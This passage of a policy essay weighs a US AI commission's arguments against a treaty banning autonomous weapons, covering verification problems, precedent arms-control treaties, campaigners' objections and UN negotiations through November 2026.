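In the same chapter, the commission recommended that the United States declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. In its online summary of the chapter, the commission says that such commitments "would not be verifiable" but "could still be stabilizing". Countries would have less reason to build risky automated launch systems if they were confident that others weren't building them.

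The idea came partly from outside the commission. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, writes that arms control experts urged the commission in November 2020 to insist on human control over nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association, which published his article, organised the meeting where they did so.

It seems contradictory to accept an unverifiable promise on nuclear launch but reject one on autonomous weapons. The best answer is that states have different incentives to cheat in the two cases. In the nuclear case, as the commission describes it, each side would rather not automate its launch decisions as long as it believes the others haven't. A promise can help there because nobody gains much by breaking it. The commission wrongly calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does,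 so a promise that nobody can check is worth very little.

Autonomous weapons are probably closer to a real prisoner's dilemma. They could win battles, especially when an enemy is jamming communications, so a state might want them whether or not its rivals had them. The United States also gave up nothing by making the nuclear pledge, because it repeated existing policy.

The comparison shows that a lack of verification is not enough reason to reject an agreement, but it doesn't refute the commission. The commission also needed to show that states would gain from cheating, and it argues this in its strategic objection, not its technical one. Its advice on nuclear weapons has held up well so far. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without any means of verifying compliance.

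### Treaties on landmines and biological weapons

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has no routine inspections. Its members report on their own stockpiles and can ask for a fact-finding mission if they suspect a violation. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The United States stayed out but almost completely stopped using such mines after 1991. So a treaty with weak verification can change what armies do, even some that never sign it.

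A landmine ban is easier to verify, though, because mines stay in the ground, where deminers can find them, while an autonomous strike may leave the same wreckage as a remotely controlled one. The treaty's record also supports the commission's worry about who bears the burden. Russia never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. In 2025 five US allies, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, decided to leave, citing the Russian threat.

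The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a harder test because it has no verification system. The Soviet Union helped to launch it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which is just what the commission meant by an empty commitment. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

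States later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. That is close to the commission's argument about weapon code. Yet almost every country now belongs to the convention, and no government openly defends having biological weapons. The United States stayed in too, so its leaders evidently thought an unverified ban was better than none. But the United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little military use for them, which is not how it sees autonomous weapons.

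In both treaties, the United States accepted the risk that compliance could not be verified when it cared less about the weapon. That risk is therefore an incomplete reason for refusing a ban on autonomous weapons, although neither treaty shows that such a ban would work.

### Checking attacks instead of code

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to verify human control without revealing code. Each time a weapon attacked, the system would record what the operator saw, the operator's command and the commander's authorisation. It would then compute a hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record. The state would keep the record secret but commit itself to the hash. If an attack later looked suspicious,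 inspectors could ask for that one record and check that it matched the hash.

The commission recommended research on a very similar idea, though it did not cite Gubrud and Altmann in the chapter. It suggested that weapons could produce "authenticatable records of operation", which inspectors could check at short notice if they suspected a violation. The commission had therefore identified a possible answer to its own objection, but it considered the technology unready and wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop it.

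Such records would address the point about secrecy fairly well, because a state would reveal the details of one attack and none of its code. But a state could leave an attack out of its records and deny responsibility, and investigators would then have to prove whose weapon it was. A record could also show that an operator pressed a button without showing that the operator had time to think. The biggest gap is that a weapon could have perfect records in peacetime and an autonomous mode that its owner saves for war.

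Records could therefore help to verify a ban on *using* autonomous weapons, but would do very little to verify a ban on developing or possessing them. The commission rejected a treaty against "development, deployment, or use", and its argument still holds for development.

Proposals from 2026 would make record-keeping easier, although their purpose is domestic accountability. The Senate committee's draft bill would require weapons to record their target selection data and logic, and would set up a database of failures and near misses. Deveraux suggests a similar database, modelled on the military's system for aviation accidents. Neither plan gives foreign inspectors access.

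Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements is about the data centres where companies train large models. These data centres are hard to hide because they are enormous and use a lot of electricity. Verification methods designed for them are poorly suited to weapons, because a drone's targeting software can run on a chip small enough to hold in one hand.

None of these proposals fully meets the commission's objection. The record-based schemes come closest. The main things they lack are large-scale testing and governments willing to open their records to a rival. The commission's research programme could have helped with the testing, but it would not have solved the problem of an autonomous mode that stays switched off until a war begins.

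## What did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots object to, and what has become of its treaty?

Work attacked the campaign's treaty well before the commission rejected it. At an AI conference at Johns Hopkins University in August 2019, he called the campaign's position "unethical" and then "immoral". According to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*, he accused campaigners of accepting more deaths among American troops and civilians "on the off chance that sometime in the future this weapon will exist". He meant a weapon that would choose its own targets and fight without human direction or supervision. He said it didn't exist and might never be feasible, and there was no evidence a Western army would use it.

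If the treaty covered only that weapon, it would cause no deaths, because armies would be giving up something they neither had nor wanted. Work's charge therefore depends on his other claim, that the ban's wording was broad enough to outlaw AI that helps analysts, artillery crews and pilots find targets more precisely. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, replied that he had misunderstood. The campaign wanted a treaty requiring "meaningful human control over the use of force", which would in effect prohibit fully autonomous weapons. On her account, analysts could keep using AI tools. Work had a better case on borderline weapons, such as the American bomb whose 40 munitions each find a vehicle, because it is unclear how much control counts as "meaningful".

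Wareham agreed that the weapons did not yet exist and said this was the point of a pre-emptive ban. There is less time left for such a ban than there was in 2019. Activists say armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently in a few conflicts, though not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The new command may keep its weapons under close supervision, but Work's assurance that Western armies would not be interested is now less comforting.

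Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sympathised with the campaign but did not belong to it, answered Work more precisely. He agreed that robot tanks and fighter jets were not the greatest danger. He feared cheap swarms of drones that terrorists or ruthless governments could use for mass killing, and said this objection did not apply to undersea weapons or air superiority fighters. He thought it unreasonable to call campaigners immoral for disagreeing about how likely misuse was. He said Work should instead propose treaty language that allowed his "beneficial" uses and prevented weapons of mass destruction.

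Russell also noted that Work had offered no way to stop anyone from using such weapons in large numbers. He doubted that major powers would accept low limits on small autonomous weapons if the weapons stayed legal, so he considered a global ban essential. The commission's final report did not address his challenge and proposed no treaty language for small, cheap weapons.

### Arms races and proliferation

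When the commission discussed its draft in January 2021, Wareham said that its emphasis on competing with Chinese and Russian investments "only serves to encourage arms races". In March the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the campaign, called the final report "shocking and frightening", according to the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. He warned that it could lead to the spread of weapons that decide whom to kill and to "grave violations of international law".

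The commission replied to the arms-race objection by arguing that rivals were building these weapons anyway and that forces without AI would be "outmatched and paralysed by the complexity of battle". That may be a good reason for the United States to compete, but the commission did not refute Wareham's point that competing speeds up the race. It also described how the race could become dangerous. As the weapons spread, states could feel pressure to field "new and untested systems" and to prefer designs that react quickly, which would leave people less time to intervene.

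The commission wanted the United States to discuss military AI in its existing security dialogue with Russia and to start a similar dialogue with China, which had resisted the idea for nearly a decade. The three countries could then agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent naval incidents at sea. They could also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their weapons, so that a conflict could not escalate in certain ways without a person intervening.

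These measures could make an accidental war less likely. But none of them limits how many weapons a country builds or how quickly it fields them, so Wareham's objection stands. American restraint alone wouldn't end the race either, which is a problem for the campaign.

The commission and Sharkey both saw proliferation as a danger but disagreed about how to address it. Dastin and Dave reported that the panel preferred anti-proliferation work to a treaty. For advanced weapons, the commission recommended research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming them. The precedent it had in mind was from the 1970s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. However, the commission admitted in an endnote that there might be no equivalent for AI that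 could be shared without also making the other side's weapons much better.

It offered even less against makeshift weapons that people assemble from commercial parts. It wrote that these would be "particularly difficult to control via regulation" and recommended intelligence sharing and police work. A treaty wouldn't bind terrorists either, but Russell worried about technology that states develop for their own armies and that then spreads to others. A treaty could reduce that risk, because a state that never mass-produces a weapon has fewer to lose or sell. The commission did not weigh this benefit when it rejected a ban.

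### Accountability and the law

The commission responded to the campaign's objection about blame for war crimes by saying that a person "can and should be held accountable" for an autonomous weapon's development, testing, use and behaviour. It argued that once someone has authorised an attack on "a target or group of targets", the weapon can complete the remaining steps while people remain accountable.

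This is convincing for a semi-autonomous weapon, but less so for one that searches a large area for its own targets. The commission says in an endnote that the commander is "clearly accountable" if a properly tested weapon "correctly carries out the commander's intent", but the campaign is more concerned about cases in which the weapon fails to do so.

Suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley, and it instead destroys a tractor carrying farm workers. The commander followed the rules and the engineers met the required standard. Nobody intended the deaths or knowingly ran an unreasonable risk, so there may be nobody to convict. The commission wrote that states must have procedures to ensure "individual accountability", but did not say who would be accountable in a case like this.

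The commission could fairly reply that the same gap exists today, since often nobody is guilty of a crime when a pilot makes an honest and reasonable mistake. The campaign's objection is strongest if autonomy makes such cases more common or makes recklessness harder to prove. Both seem plausible when responsibility is divided among a commander, a manufacturer and several teams of testers.

The commission accepted that some weapons need more human control than others. It wrote that a weapon operating for a long time in a city may require more frequent authorisation than one underwater or in space, and that at certain points a person should review the weapon's status before it continues. This is close to what the campaign calls meaningful human control, but the commission would require these checks only "when feasible and deemed necessary", which leaves the decision to each country's armed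 forces. Wareham had argued in 2019 that national policies were not enough and that new international law was needed.

Sharkey's prediction about violations of the law and the commission's judgment could both be right. The commission argued that a careful military can use autonomous weapons lawfully, while Sharkey predicted that many weapons will be used unlawfully. The commission itself warned that the United States could not assume that other countries would design their weapons to follow international humanitarian law. It gave a reasonable answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are illegal in themselves, but not to the worry that more of them would mean more violations. Sharkey gave the BBC no evidence of how often violations would happen.

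### The commissioners' employers

The complaint that the commissioners' employers stood to gain from defence spending had some basis. The BBC reported that many of these employers had bid for government AI work, including a $10 billion Pentagon deal that Microsoft won and Amazon was challenging in court. It also noted that the commissioners served "in a personal capacity".

That is only a partial answer, because serving in a personal capacity doesn't remove a financial interest. Still, the Microsoft deal was for cloud computing, which the Pentagon would need whether or not a treaty banned autonomous weapons. The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to be suspicious of the commission's advice to spend more on AI than of its advice on a treaty. Work's seat on Raytheon's board is more relevant to the advice on a treaty.

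### Votes at the United Nations

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2023). That December the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) records. A second resolution received 166 votes in December 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

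The Assembly's disarmament committee votes on each resolution first. It approved the 2025 text by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted there for the next resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

These majorities are large partly because the resolutions call for little. The 2025 text urged states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", so voting for it did not mean voting for a ban. The campaign called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiating.

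A better measure of support is the campaign's count during the UN weapons convention's review conference in November 2026. Midway through the conference, 98 states backed a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In January 2021, the campaign counted 30 states that wanted a ban. Support has clearly grown, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because a binding agreement could allow some autonomous weapons under restrictions.

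*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that the two countries opposed two other resolutions on military AI on the day of the 2025 committee vote. One, on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. A country can oppose that resolution and still insist on human control of nuclear launches, but the commission had wanted the United States to lead other countries on this subject.

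### The November 2026 conference

The General Assembly can recommend a treaty by majority vote, but the UN weapons convention talks work by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. In September 2026, a group of experts from these countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement partly answered the commission's objection that states could not agree on a definition. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the group's final report a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it thought the talks had made more progress than the report showed.

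Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Guterres urged the delegates to include "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to meet informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, Stanciuc reported.

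*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which supports a treaty. By Friday evening the majority had begun making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. A binding "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

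The conference agreed on that version, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The result could still be a binding agreement, but the decision doesn't require one. Løvold blames both countries in his headline, though the last-minute objections he describes came from Russia. Other governments also helped weaken the text. According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, while France and Germany supported compromises.

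The American position has changed little since the commission endorsed it. The optional guidelines that the United States proposed resemble the "international standards of practice" that the commission recommended instead of a ban. The commission had warned that Russia would make an empty promise, but in Geneva Russia refused to make any promise at all. That refusal supports the commission's view that a treaty would not restrain Russia, but the consensus rule also let Russia hold back every other country.

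China's position is less clear. Breaking Defense reported that in 2019 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons while reserving the right to develop and build them. The EU diplomats did not list it among the countries resisting binding rules in 2026, but that doesn't show it would accept them.

### The campaign's current demand

The campaign now wants a binding treaty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. This makes Work's 2019 accusation harder to sustain, because states could ban the small anti-personnel drones that worried Russell and still allow a submarine-hunting weapon, with limits on where and when it operates. States would still have to decide which weapons to ban and which to regulate. The chair of the November conference, Julien Thöni, said that this work lay ahead, according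 to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

The Brussels Times also reported that the campaign called the new mandate watered-down and said it did not genuinely open the way to a binding treaty. Some of the campaign's allies have given up on the weapons convention. *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, concluded that supporters "must take the issue elsewhere".

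Supporters of a treaty could go to the General Assembly, which held consultations on the weapons in May 2025 that 96 states attended. Or willing states could write their own treaty, as they did for landmines. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. Neither route would give Russia or the United States a veto, but both would probably stay out. Supporters would have to hope that the treaty influenced them anyway, as the landmine treaty seems to have influenced the United States.
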